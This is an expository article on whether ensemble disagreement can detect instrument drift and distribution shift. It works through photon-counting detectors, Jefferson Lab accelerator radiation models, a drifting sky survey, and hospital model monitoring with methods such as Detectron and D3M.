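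In *Parameter estimation by learning quantum correlations in continuous photon-counting data* (2023), Rinaldi, González Lastre and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the detuning from 48 simulated delays. The networks were about as accurate as Bayesian inference, which uses a full model of the system to calculate the probability of every possible detuning. But the networks produced a single number with no measure of uncertainty, and the team suggested ensembles as one way to add it.

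*Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (Anteneh, 2026) built such an ensemble from ten networks. Each network receives a smoothed histogram of the 48 delays and predicts a mean and a variance for the detuning. With only 40,000 of the 4 million records that Rinaldi and colleagues had used, the ensemble was at least as accurate as a single network. These records all had the same Rabi frequency and no timing errors. Anteneh then tested the ensemble on records with a different Rabi frequency or with timing jitter.

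### Timing jitter as a detector fault

Jitter is random error in the time at which a detector registers a photon. *Superconducting single-photon detectors for integrated quantum photonics* (2026) explains that laboratories measure it by sending synchronized laser pulses to the detector and recording how much the delay between pulse and response varies. The measured jitter depends on the detector's temperature, the current through it and noise in the readout electronics.

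Jitter can also increase while the detector is working normally. *Timing Jitter Induced by Stochastic Baseline Fluctuations* (2026) found that when photons arrive in quick succession, the detector's responses to them overlap in the electronics. This shifts the signal level at random and makes the next photon seem to arrive early or late. A brighter light source can therefore increase jitter.

The simulated jitter was very large. Rinaldi and colleagues tested standard deviations of up to 1/γ, the average time the atom takes to emit a photon from its upper level. Anteneh used 0.76/γ in the accuracy tests. For an atom with an emission time of one nanosecond, 0.76/γ is 760 picoseconds, while the best superconducting detectors have a jitter of a few picoseconds. An ensemble's response to such large jitter does not show that it would respond if a good detector's jitter doubled from 3 to 6 picoseconds.

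### One warning for two causes

Both jitter and a changed Rabi frequency raised the ensemble's uncertainty. Anteneh split this uncertainty into the disagreement between networks and the noise they predicted, and the disagreement was more sensitive. Although jitter is noise, the training data contained no examples of it, and the same was true of the noise that Yong and colleagues added to a hydraulic sensor.

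*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a study of programs that outline the hippocampus in brain scans, describes the same difficulty. Poorer image quality both adds noise and makes a scan unlike the training data, so higher disagreement does not show which type of uncertainty is present.

Anteneh reports average responses and sets no alarm threshold, so the rate of false alarms on single records is unknown. Averaging over many records is practical for this instrument. At typical settings, the 48 photons in a record take about 120 emission times to arrive. With an emission time of one nanosecond and a detector that registers every photon, a thousand records would take about 0.12 milliseconds.

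The two changes affect the delays in different ways. With time measured in units of 1/γ, and both frequencies in units of γ, a formula from Rinaldi and colleagues simplifies to

average delay = 2 + (1 + 4Δ²)/(4Ω²)

The training records had Ω = 1 and detunings from 0 to 2.1. The table applies the formula to an atom with a true detuning of 0.5. Its last column gives the detuning that would produce the same average delay under training conditions.

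| Condition | Average delay | Detuning with the same average in training |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Jitter of 0.76 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Rabi frequency halved | 4.00 | 1.32 |
| Rabi frequency doubled | 2.13 | None |
| Detector misses 20% of photons | 3.13 | 0.94 |

Jitter leaves the average delay unchanged because the early and late errors cancel. It raises the standard deviation only slightly, from 2.29 to 2.41. Its clearest effect is to blur the histogram, which adds very short delays that are rare in the training records. The networks can detect jitter only from such changes in the histogram's shape.

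Halving the Rabi frequency changes the average delay to one that also occurs in training. If the networks relied on the average alone, they would all report a detuning near 1.32, and their agreement would hide a large error. They can disagree only because they also receive the shape of the histogram. Doubling the Rabi frequency lowers the average below 2.25, the minimum across the training conditions. But the average of 48 delays varies by about 0.3 from record to record, so a single record would not reveal the change.

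The last row describes a detector fault that Anteneh did not test. A detector that misses one photon in five produces the same average delay as a perfect detector with the Rabi frequency reduced by a third. By this measure, the fault resembles a weaker laser more than it resembles detector jitter. The full histograms would differ, but disagreement reduces each one to a single number, from which an operator cannot tell whether to service the detector or the laser. A pulsed-laser test of the detector or a separate measurement of the laser's power could help distinguish the two faults.

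*TRIAGE* (2026), a study of simulated robots, tries to separate the causes with two signals. A noise estimate indicates a degraded sensor, and a mismatch between the ensemble's average prediction and the robot's next observed state indicates that the robot now responds differently to commands. The second signal, which is prediction error rather than disagreement, works because the robot's next state becomes known a moment later, whereas the true detuning in the photon experiment stays unknown.

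Engineers who expect a certain amount of jitter can include it in the training data. Anteneh trained another ensemble on records with jitter of 0.76/γ, and it was much more accurate on such records than Bayesian inference that assumed a perfect detector. But after this training, disagreement among the members is less likely to reveal jitter of that size. Engineers therefore have to decide which faults to include in training and which to leave out so that disagreement can still warn of them.

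## Drift the model cannot see in an accelerator and a telescope

The simulated damage to the gyroscope and the photon detector changed the readings that the ensembles received. Equipment can also change without affecting a model's inputs, and no score computed from those inputs can then reveal the change. Goldenberg, Ahammed and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Gradient Optimization for Field Emission Management in a Superconducting Radio-Frequency Linac*, measured a partly hidden change of this kind at Jefferson Lab, an American accelerator laboratory.

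### Radiation from accelerating cavities

The laboratory's main accelerator speeds up electrons in superconducting metal chambers called cavities, with 200 in each of its two straight sections. A stronger electric field in a cavity gives the beam more energy, but above a certain strength, called the onset, electrons escape from the cavity's walls. According to Carpenter, Degtiarenko and colleagues, this emission rises non-linearly above the onset. The escaped electrons can travel through neighbouring cavities, and in one test they passed through 14 modules of cavities, more than 100 metres. They produce neutron and gamma radiation, which makes the seals of vacuum valves brittle. Particles from the damaged seals contaminate more cavities and lower their onsets.

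Goldenberg and colleagues wanted to predict this radiation from the field strengths and then find settings that produce less of it. They trained a neural network for each of 13 radiation detectors along one section. Each network receives the field strengths of the 16 cavities nearest its detector and predicts the neutron and gamma dose rates. The inputs don't include how readily each cavity emits electrons, which can change within hours or days.

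A contaminated cavity poses the same kind of problem as the drifting thermometer in the cold store, although a cavity is not a measuring instrument. Suppose a cavity starts to emit radiation at a field of 12 megavolts per metre, and each further megavolt per metre adds 1 rem per hour. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the laboratory must put up warning signs above 0.005 rem per hour.) At a field of 14 megavolts per metre, the dose rate is 2 rem per hour. If contamination lowers the onset to 10, the dose rate at the same field rises to 4. Every member of an ensemble trained before the contamination still predicts 2, so their disagreement stays the same.

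### Larger errors with nearly the same predicted uncertainty

On 9 May 2024 the team varied the cavity fields and collected 5,880 one-second measurements. They trained the networks on seven eighths of these measurements and tested them on the remaining eighth, repeating this for each eighth. They then trained the networks on all the data from 9 May and tested them on measurements from 14 May. The table gives results for neutrons at the six detectors near the cavities with the strongest fields. The other seven detectors recorded little except noise.

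| Detector | Error on 9 May (rem/h) | Error on 14 May (rem/h) | Expected calibration error, 9 May | Expected calibration error, 14 May | Correlation on 14 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2L22 | 0.052 | 0.169 | 0.066 | 0.478 | 0.850 |
| 2L23 | 0.276 | 0.267 | 0.119 | 0.442 | 0.938 |
| 2L24 | 0.259 | 0.574 | 0.129 | 0.325 | 0.303 |
| 2L25 | 0.310 | 1.210 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.766 |
| 2L26 | 0.375 | 1.518 | 0.142 | 0.490 | 0.926 |
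| 2L27 | 0.100 | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.486 | 0.962 |

The error at detector 2L26 quadrupled in five days. The average predicted uncertainty rose only slightly across the detectors, so it gave almost no warning.

For numerical predictions, the expected calibration error is the average gap, over 100 comparisons, between the share of measurements that should fall within a predicted range and the share that does. The worst possible value is 0.5, which occurs if, for example, every measurement lies far above the predicted range. The value of 0.490 at 2L26 is close to that limit.

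Drift may not explain the whole increase in calibration error. The 9 May calibration errors come from the training data, while the 9 May prediction errors come from held-out data. At 2L23, the prediction error was no larger on 14 May than on the held-out data, yet the calibration error almost quadrupled. Some of the increase at every detector may therefore reflect the change from training data to new data, so the prediction errors are better evidence of drift.

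Operations staff identified two changes. A new source of emission became active near detector 2L25 between the two dates. Staff had also bypassed a cavity shortly after the measurements on 9 May and redistributed its share of the acceleration, which greatly lowered the radiation at 2L26. A third change may have occurred near 2L24. The network there predicted a large drop in radiation between 10:20 and 10:35 on 14 May, but the drop appeared only at 2L25, further along the accelerator. Goldenberg and colleagues suggest that a cavity's emission had shifted in that direction.

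A new source of emission changes the relation between the fields and the radiation, because the same fields now produce more of it. Bypassing a cavity and redistributing its acceleration changes the fields, which are the model's inputs. A plot of the field settings shows that they differed between the days, so some of the drift was visible in the inputs, yet the predicted uncertainty barely changed.

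### Retraining with half an hour of data

On 19 May the team used the networks to choose new field settings and applied them to the accelerator. Before the change, the networks predicted a total gamma dose rate of 241 rem per hour across the detectors, while the measured total was 300. The neutron totals were much closer, at 18.6 predicted and 19.0 measured. The networks predicted that the new settings would cut both kinds of radiation by about 60%, but neutron radiation fell by 45% and gamma radiation by 41%.

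Despite these errors, the correlation between predicted and measured totals was about 0.99. The networks were still useful for choosing settings, because a constant error doesn't change which settings have the lowest predicted radiation. But it would mislead someone who needed the dose rate itself.

The team also briefly retrained the networks on 1,733 measurements collected over 30 minutes earlier that day. Errors on the demonstration data fell in 9 of the 12 combinations of detector and radiation type. For neutrons at 2L26, the error fell from 1.048 to 0.378 rem per hour. Most of the improvement came from shifting the predictions by a constant, and the team suggests that retraining only the constants in the networks' last layer might be enough in such cases.

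However, a constant shift does not show what caused it. Goldenberg and colleagues mention drift in the radiation detectors as one possibility, and they have seen the background level rise and fall without any apparent link to new emission. If a detector's offset has drifted, the retrained network learns to reproduce the detector's error.

Ahammed, Carpenter and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer learning for field emission mitigation in CEBAF SRF cavities*, tried to keep a model current without special measurement sessions. They used data from normal operation, when cavities often switch off and recover, which changes the fields without a planned test. According to Goldenberg and colleagues, the work covered only one part of the accelerator and had too little data, but it suggested that data from normal operation can help in some cases.

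Updating has also worked on a longer record from fusion research. *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science* (2025) describes a model whose uncertainty rose as the data moved away from its training range. Updating the model after each experimental run cut its miscalibration from about 22% to 7%. That comparison used the best single model from the ensemble, which based its uncertainty on distance from the training data, so the result does not measure disagreement between models.

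### Would an ensemble have disagreed?

Goldenberg and colleagues estimated uncertainty with quantile regression rather than an ensemble. In quantile regression, a network learns to predict a value that a chosen share of measurements should fall below. For the 84% quantile, training penalises each unit of underestimation by 0.84 and each unit of overestimation by 0.16, so the total penalty is smallest when 84% of the measurements lie below the prediction. The team took half the distance between the 16% and 84% quantiles as the uncertainty. If these quantiles are 3.0 and 3.4 rem per hour, the uncertainty is 0.2 rem per hour.

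This method estimates how much the dose rate varied at similar fields during training, which is mainly aleatoric uncertainty. It does not specifically train the network to report a wider range for unfamiliar fields. An ensemble's members might have disagreed about the new field settings on 14 May, so this study's flat uncertainty is not evidence that disagreement would also have stayed flat.

The result for the new source of emission does carry over, because the proof holds for any kind of model: scores computed only from the inputs miss changes that affect only the relation between inputs and outputs. Goldenberg and colleagues similarly conclude that it may be almost impossible for their own model to predict higher uncertainty after such a change when its only inputs are the fields.

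Two earlier accelerator studies differ on how quantile regression responds when the inputs do change. In *Uncertainty Aware ML-based surrogate models for particle accelerators*, Schram, Rajput and colleagues (2022) modelled a magnet power supply at Fermilab. They trained the models without high values of one input, then tested them on a record that included those values. The calibration error of quantile regression rose from 0.015 to 0.275 because its predicted uncertainty was much too small. The error rose less, from 0.014 to 0.091, for a network designed to preserve distances between inputs. The researchers left out ensembles because training and running several models takes more computing time and memory.

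Convery, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Virtual Diagnostic of Particle Accelerators*, compared quantile regression with an ensemble. They trained 16 networks with different random starts and data samples to predict the shape of an electron bunch from a spectrum. For a bunch from another operating mode of the accelerator, both the ensemble's spread and the quantile range were unusually wide. But they showed only one such bunch, and its spectrum looked different from the usual ones. They named slow drift as another possible source of unfamiliar data but did not test it.

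One could test this directly with the Jefferson Lab measurements by training ten copies of each network on the 9 May data and measuring their disagreement on the 14 May data. The redistributed fields might raise the disagreement near 2L26. The new source of emission could not raise it at 2L25, so any increase there would have to come from changes in the fields.

More recent work on ensembles for accelerators has concentrated on calibrating the size of the uncertainty under fixed conditions. For example, *A Surrogate Model for Proton Spectrum Prediction* (2026) combines ensemble disagreement with a noise estimate for laser-accelerated protons, then rescales the combined uncertainty using 102 held-out cases. This corrects the uncertainty for cases like those 102, but the correction could become wrong under drift.

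A larger ensemble or a more flexible network would not supply the missing information either. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), a study of devices that handle tiny volumes of fluid, concludes that more model capacity cannot reconstruct physics that the recorded inputs leave out. Its deep ensemble did become less certain on shifted data, and the spread tracked the error in two datasets but not in a third. On one group of unfamiliar devices, the predicted range became about 110,000 times as wide, which would trigger an alarm but is useless as an estimate of the error.

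### More confidence and more error in a drifting survey

In the accelerator, conditions changed after training. An instrument can also drift while scientists are collecting the data they will draw conclusions from. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, studied this case with a simulation and then applied it to astronomical brightness measurements.

Their simulation estimates one fixed quantity, θ, from repeated readings. Reading number t is

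y_t = θ + ε_t + b_t

Here ε_t is random noise with a variance of 1, and b_t is the instrument's offset, which grows by 0.002 with each reading. The true value of θ is zero. The estimation method assumes that there is no drift, so its estimate is almost exactly the average of all readings so far. It reports an uncertainty of about 1/√n after n readings. The average offset is 0.001(n + 1), which gives these expected values:

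| Readings | Reported uncertainty | Average error due to drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

At first, more readings reduce the error by averaging out the noise. After about 80 readings, the growing offset adds more error than averaging removes, so the typical error increases. By 1,000 readings, the error is more than 30 times the reported uncertainty. When Zhang and Li removed the drift, the error kept shrinking as readings accumulated.

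They also tried using only the latest 200 readings, as engineers often do when conditions change. At reading 1,000, the average offset over this window is 1.80, worse than the 1.00 over all the data. A short window helps to follow a changing quantity, but here the quantity is fixed and the latest readings are the least accurate.

Zhang and Li did not test an ensemble, but the effect of drift on one is easy to calculate. If each member averages a random resample of the readings, the standard deviation between members falls from 0.10 after 100 readings to 0.04 after 1,000, while the error they share grows from 0.10 to 1.00 because they all rely on the same drifting instrument.

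The simulation is entirely synthetic, and Zhang and Li describe it as a worst case. Real drift may be partly observable or may average out over time. Their claim that no internal check can detect the drift is too strong for this example. They report that the differences between the readings and the final estimate average nearly zero, but this is true of any set of readings compared with its own average. A straight line fitted to the first 300 readings would typically have a slope three times its standard error, and with 1,000 readings the ratio would be 18. Anyone who plotted a trend would notice the change but, as with the two thermometers, could not tell its cause from the readings alone.

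Zhang and Li illustrate this with real data from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which photographed one strip of sky repeatedly over many years. They calculated the average colour of a selected group of stars in the strip, where colour means the difference between a star's brightness through a green filter and a red one. The average shifted steadily from year to year, and the trend was statistically significant. They attribute it to calibration drift because the average colour of such stars should stay constant. This outside knowledge let them interpret the trend as an error. They do not identify a cause, so a gradual change in which stars entered the average could also have contributed.

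Colour also stays the same when drift affects both filters equally. If dust on the telescope's mirror dims the light through both filters by 2%, every star looks fainter, but the difference between the filters does not change on astronomers' logarithmic brightness scale. The steady shift in colour can therefore reveal only drift that affects the filters unequally, just as disagreement between the two thermometers depended only on the difference between their readings.

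### Adding the instrument's state as an input

In both cases, the hidden condition could be recorded and given to the model as an input. In the cavity example, a field of 14 produced a dose rate of 2 when the onset was 12 and 4 when the onset was 10. A model given only the field therefore faces a correct answer that changes as contamination lowers the onset. Adding the onset as an input gives (14, 12) and (14, 10) their own fixed answers, and contamination then shifts the input from the first to the second. Ensemble disagreement can in principle detect that shift.

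Whether an ensemble warns of drift in a measured input depends on its training data. Suppose engineers add room temperature, measured relative to its usual value, as an input to a linear ensemble, and the temperature never varied during training. The input was then always zero, so each member keeps its random starting weight for it. If these weights have a standard deviation of α and the temperature later rises by 5 degrees, the members' predictions spread by 5α. This disagreement warns of the drift, but it appears even if temperature has no effect on the correct answer. If the temperature did vary during training, the members learn its effect, correct for it and continue to agree, which is the better outcome.

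Many engineers train with a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero, as Goldenberg and colleagues did. Over a long training run, this penalty can erase the random initial weights on an input that never varied. That input then has no effect on any member's output, so the ensemble's disagreement gives no warning if it later drifts.

*Robust Errant Beam Prognostics with Conditional Modeling for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Schram and colleagues, 2023) tested beam settings as added inputs on an accelerator in Tennessee that fires 60 pulses of protons a second. The networks check normal pulses for signs that a later one will go astray. One network received eight beam settings along with each pulse and trained on data from eight configurations of the machine. It caught 33.1% of the pulses that preceded faults, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Separate networks for each configuration, without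 the settings, caught 23.7%.

The average result was better with the added settings, but the ranges over ten training runs overlapped, from 27% to 41% with the settings and from 14% to 36% without. The network with the settings was also trained on data from all eight configurations, and the team credits this for the improvement. A network trained on all the data without the settings would have shown how much the settings helped. The team says it has not tested the method on ageing components or field emission, the problem at Jefferson Lab.

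Operators choose beam settings and can record them, but wear and contamination are harder to record. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Lin and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding model inputs for changes in measured settings and treats drift from unmeasured causes as a separate problem. Sometimes an investigation can trace unexplained drift to something already being recorded. At the SPEAR3 accelerator in California, operators often had to correct the beam's path, and a search through the recorded signals found that the drift most closely followed the readings of an air-temperature sensor, probably because parts of the machine expanded and contracted. An engineer could now give a model that temperature, but only because someone had installed the sensor before anyone knew that it mattered.

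At Jefferson Lab, the most useful added input would be each cavity's onset. But according to *CEBAF Experience with Field Emission* (2025), staff remeasure the onsets of the cavity types with the strongest fields before annual maintenance periods. The new source of emission appeared within five days, so an onset input would still have held its old value on 14 May. The members would have kept agreeing on a prediction that no longer fit the cavity.

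A model can also infer the accelerator's state from its output. *Inverse modelling of a laser-plasma accelerator* (2026) describes a simulated run of 300 laser shots in which the laser's strength fell by 5%. A model that worked backwards from the electron beam recovered 94% of this trend. It also estimated a 1.4% fall in gas pressure that had not happened, so it attributed some of the drift to the wrong cause. A real accelerator might also have faults outside the model's list of possible causes, which the simulated run did not include.

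Rajput, Lin and colleagues warn that each added input also brings another sensor that can fail. If engineers already know that a recorded temperature or onset matters, they can set a limit on it directly, without an ensemble. Disagreement is more useful for detecting unusual combinations of inputs, such as a field and an onset that are each within their normal range but never occurred together in training.

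Zhang and Li also recommend recording the condition of the observing process and suspending conclusions when nobody can verify that condition. But for slow ageing, a perfect record may not be enough. Suppose a telescope's readings rise by r per year because the stars are changing and by k per year because the detector is ageing. The detector's age increases in step with the calendar, so astronomers can measure only the sum, r + k, from the readings. A model that takes the age as an input can fit the readings equally well with the whole trend assigned to the detector, to the stars, or to any mixture of the two. To find k, astronomers need to check the detector regularly against a source known to have constant brightness.

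## Hospital models and the link between disagreement and lost accuracy

Accelerator operators can compare a prediction with a radiation reading within seconds, but hospitals often have to wait for the correct answer. If a model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, staff may need two weeks to find out if it was right. Meanwhile, laboratories replace scanners, change the stains they use on tissue slides and record patient data differently. Not all of these changes make a model less accurate, so a useful alarm would sound only when accuracy has fallen.

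The visible size of a change in the data is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's accuracy. In *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) blacked out the corners of images of handwritten digits. A network still classified them with nearly 100% accuracy, because the digits sit in the middle. Ginsberg also trained a network on records from Cleveland and Hungary to detect heart disease from nine facts about each patient. Records from Switzerland and Long Beach looked similar when plotted, but the network's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

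### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that disagreement can be used to estimate a network's error rate without knowing the correct answers. They trained pairs of networks on the same data and counted how often the two gave different labels. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images could disagree on 0% to 20% of them, but the measured disagreement rate was close to the error rate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks that differed only in their random starts had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images.

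Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble's confidence is calibrated. Confidence here means the share of members that choose a label. Suppose 80% of an ensemble's members give answer A for a group of scans and 20% give answer B. Two members picked at random differ if one says A and the other says B, so the disagreement rate is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

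If the confidence is calibrated, A is the correct answer for 80% of these scans. A randomly picked member is wrong if it predicts A when B is correct, or B when A is correct. The probability of this is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. The correct answers are split in the same proportions as the members' votes, so a randomly picked member is as likely to differ from the correct answer as from another member's prediction.

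Now suppose the scanner drifts, and A is correct for only half of the scans that look like this. The error rate becomes

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50

The members still vote 80 to 20, so their disagreement stays at 0.32. More generally, if a share q of the members says A and A is correct for a share r of the scans, then

error − disagreement = (2q − 1)(q − r)

In the example, the gap between error and disagreement is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. For a given amount of overconfidence, q − r, the gap grows as the members agree more. If they all say A, disagreement is zero and the error is 1 − r. If they split evenly, disagreement and error are both 0.5, whatever the correct answers are.

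The equality applies to the average member, but a hospital would normally use the majority vote. In the example, the majority vote is wrong for 20% of scans before the drift and 50% after it, so even in the calibrated case its error rate is not 0.32.

### The equality under changed conditions

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking that confidence is calibrated on new data requires the correct answers for that data, and anyone who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think one can usually assume good calibration on familiar data.

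Kirsch and Gal also showed that calibration gets worse when it matters most. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken photographs from another collection. Calibration was markedly worse on CINIC-10 than on the original test images, and on both sets it deteriorated as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. Even so, the error rose almost linearly with disagreement. In that experiment, disagreement was still a useful relative measure of error, although the proof no longer explained why.

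Jiang and colleagues had also seen mixed results. They trained networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pre-trained on a large photograph collection, the equality held approximately in all but three combinations of training and test pictures. Two of the exceptions involved networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches.

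A much larger comparison suggests that calibration isn't always necessary. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets with changed conditions. One method predicts each model's accuracy from how often the model agrees with others. That method's scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with true accuracy on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method.

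One of those datasets contains microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, which vary for technical reasons such as the conditions on the day. The models were poorly calibrated on the new batches, but ranking them by agreement closely matched ranking them by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.979. On drawings, toys and other renditions of everyday objects, the models were much better calibrated, but the correlation was lower, at 0.926.

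Other medical images gave the opposite result. The correlation was −0.637 on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, and −0.530 on chest X-rays, so models that agreed more tended to be less accurate. Yu and colleagues ran the X-ray test only on women who were ill, a group on which models tend to do badly. If most models wrongly classify these patients as healthy, they agree on the wrong answer, which could make the correlation negative.

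Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, found that calibration did matter on artificially corrupted photographs. Some methods for predicting accuracy rely on a pattern in which disagreement on corrupted images rises linearly with disagreement on clean ones. This pattern disappeared as calibration worsened.

Schirmer and colleagues also found that a measure can be better at detecting a change but worse at estimating its harm. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence separated corrupted from clean images with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.795 for the share of differing labels. But when they used the measures to estimate error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the divergence was typically off by 19.6% and the share of differing labels by 8.1%.

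Yu and colleagues' high correlations also don't show whether agreement can warn a hospital that its model has become less accurate. Yu and colleagues ranked different models on the same data, but a hospital needs to follow one model as its data change. If drift made every model 20 percentage points less accurate without changing how often they agreed, agreement would still rank the models perfectly but would give no warning of the loss.

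### Searching for a model that disagrees

Ordinary ensemble members differ by chance, so they may agree on new inputs even when other models that fit the training data equally well would give different answers. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) therefore searched for disagreement on purpose in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They call an input shift harmful if it may weaken a model's predictions. Their method, Detectron, takes a small batch of new, unlabeled inputs and trains further classifiers to contradict the deployed model on that batch while still answering correctly on the original training data.

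Detectron weights the new inputs so lightly that contradicting the deployed model on all of them counts for less than getting one more training example right. If the training data largely determine the answers on the new batch, the classifiers can't contradict the deployed model without making mistakes on familiar examples. If they can contradict it without such mistakes, the training data didn't fully determine those answers, and the deployed model's answers there are partly guesses.

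Detectron trains several classifiers in turn, and each one works only on the inputs where all the earlier ones agreed with the deployed model. The score is the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagrees with that model. Ginsberg ran the same procedure on 100 batches of familiar data that the deployed model had not seen, then set the threshold so that 5% of these batches would raise an alarm. With 50 images per batch, Detectron flagged 83% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10.

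The search has to be limited because a flexible network that trains for too long also learns to disagree with the deployed model on familiar batches. Disagreement then no longer distinguishes new data from old.

In the two-thermometer example, every model that fits the training data has weights w and 1 − w, so it predicts 10 + 2w for readings of 12 and 10. A deliberate search can choose w to make this prediction as different as possible from the deployed model's, so the result no longer depends on the scale of the random starts. For readings of 12 and 12, every choice of w gives 12. Searching therefore makes drift in one sensor easier to detect, but not drift that affects both equally.

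Detectron is also awkward to run in a hospital because each check requires training new models and having access to the original training data, which may be confidential patient records.

### How D3M works

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed D3M to avoid both requirements. It works in three stages and uses random sampling instead of the search.

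1. **Train.** Engineers train one network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The deployed model's answer is the class with the highest average probability over this range.
2. **Record disagreement on good data.** D3M draws a batch of familiar inputs that were not used for training. It then makes 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch. For each input in each set, it draws scores from the plausible range, turns them into probabilities and picks a class at random according to those probabilities. It calculates what share of each set differs from the deployed model's answers and keeps only the largest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
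3. **Monitor.** D3M calculates the maximum disagreement rate for a batch of new inputs in exactly the same way. With a target of 10% false alarms, it raises an alarm if the result reaches the 90th percentile of the 1,000 recorded values.

For example, suppose the 90th percentile of the disagreement rate for batches of 20 patients is 0.60. If, among the 5,000 sets, the one that differs most from the deployed model does so on 13 of 20 new patients, the rate is 0.65 and D3M raises an alarm.

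In small batches, the rate can take only a few values, so an alarm can miss its false-alarm target. With 10 patients, the rate moves in steps of 0.1. If 700 of the recorded values are 0.4 or less, 250 are 0.5 and 50 are 0.6, the 90th percentile is 0.5. An alarm at 0.5 or above would sound for 30% of normal batches.

D3M's score reflects the random picking of answers as well as disagreement between models. Suppose every plausible version of the last layer gives each of 20 patients a 60% chance of survival and a 40% chance of death. The versions agree completely, but answers picked at random from these probabilities still differ from the deployed model's answer about 40% of the time. Among 5,000 sets of answers, the one with the most differences would typically differ on about 16 of the 20 patients, a rate of 0.8.

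Nguyen and colleagues added the random picking because versions that differ only in the last layer mostly agreed with the average. The resulting score combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Kirsch and Gal make the similar point that disagreement also equals error for a single calibrated network if one picks two answers at random from its probabilities.

### Detection rates on three datasets

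Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy. The heart disease test uses the same hospitals as Ginsberg's. For Camelyon17, they trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on a hospital with different staining and imaging, so this test is the closest of the three to a change of instrument. The table gives the percentage of changed batches that each method flagged and, for D3M, the standard deviation over ten training runs.

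| Data | Inputs per batch | D3M | Detectron | Ensemble entropy | Old-or-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 38 ± 19 | 24 | 13 | 15 |
| | 20 | 25 ± 28 | 57 | 32 | 51 |
| | 50 | 69 ± 33 | 82 | 64 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 40 ± 10 | 37 | 33 | 3 |
| | 20 | 45 ± 10 | 54 | 52 | 4 |
| | 50 | 74 ± 12 | 83 | 68 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 89 ± 20 | 97 | 14 | 11 |
| | 20 | 93 ± 5 | 100 | 26 | 59 |
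| | 50 | 99 ± 2 | 96 | 82 | 59 |

The fifth column comes from an ordinary deep ensemble, but the test compared the entropy of its predictions on old and new data. The poor results on small batches of slides therefore don't show that the members agreed. The last column comes from a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, not to perform the medical task.

Detectron had a higher detection rate than D3M in six of the nine comparisons. D3M's detection rate rose with larger batches. With 100 inputs, it was 93% for heart disease, 91% for CIFAR-10.1 and 100% for Camelyon17. With 200, it was at least 99% for all three. On small batches of heart patients, D3M's performance varied greatly between training runs, so a hospital that trained the monitor once might get one that caught most bad batches or hardly any.

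Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate was below 10%, and kept training until they had ten. A hospital could apply the same check, which needs only familiar data. But the team also chose D3M's settings for each batch size partly by how well they detected the changes being tested. A hospital preparing for an unknown change has no examples of it, so it should expect lower detection rates.

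The comparison with Detectron may also favour D3M. Nguyen and colleagues say that all methods had a false-alarm target of 10%, but their figure of 83% for Detectron on 50 CIFAR-10.1 images matches Ginsberg's result with a 5% target. If they reused that result, the comparison allowed D3M twice as many false alarms as Detectron.

All three changes reduced accuracy, so a method that reacted to any change, harmful or not, would also have scored well. It is easy to read too much into a high detection rate. On Camelyon17, D3M and Detectron almost always detected the new hospital, yet Yu and colleagues found that agreement ranked models in the wrong order on slides from the same collection.

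### Hospital admissions

Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to test whether D3M ignores harmless changes. According to the paper's project page, the data came from GEMINI, a collection of hospital records. The model predicts death within 14 days, using about 900 features, including diagnoses plus laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours. Each batch contained 200 patients, and the false-alarm target was 5%.

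The team first trained a model on older admissions and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021, and its performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, while methods that measure the distance between old and new input distributions raised many for the later periods. The patients or their records had evidently changed in ways that made little difference to the predictions.

To create a harmful change, the team trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches that included patients over 85. As the share of older patients grew, performance fell and D3M raised alarms more often. The distance-based methods also detected this change. A simple age limit would have detected it too, since every added patient was more than 30 years older than anyone in the training data.

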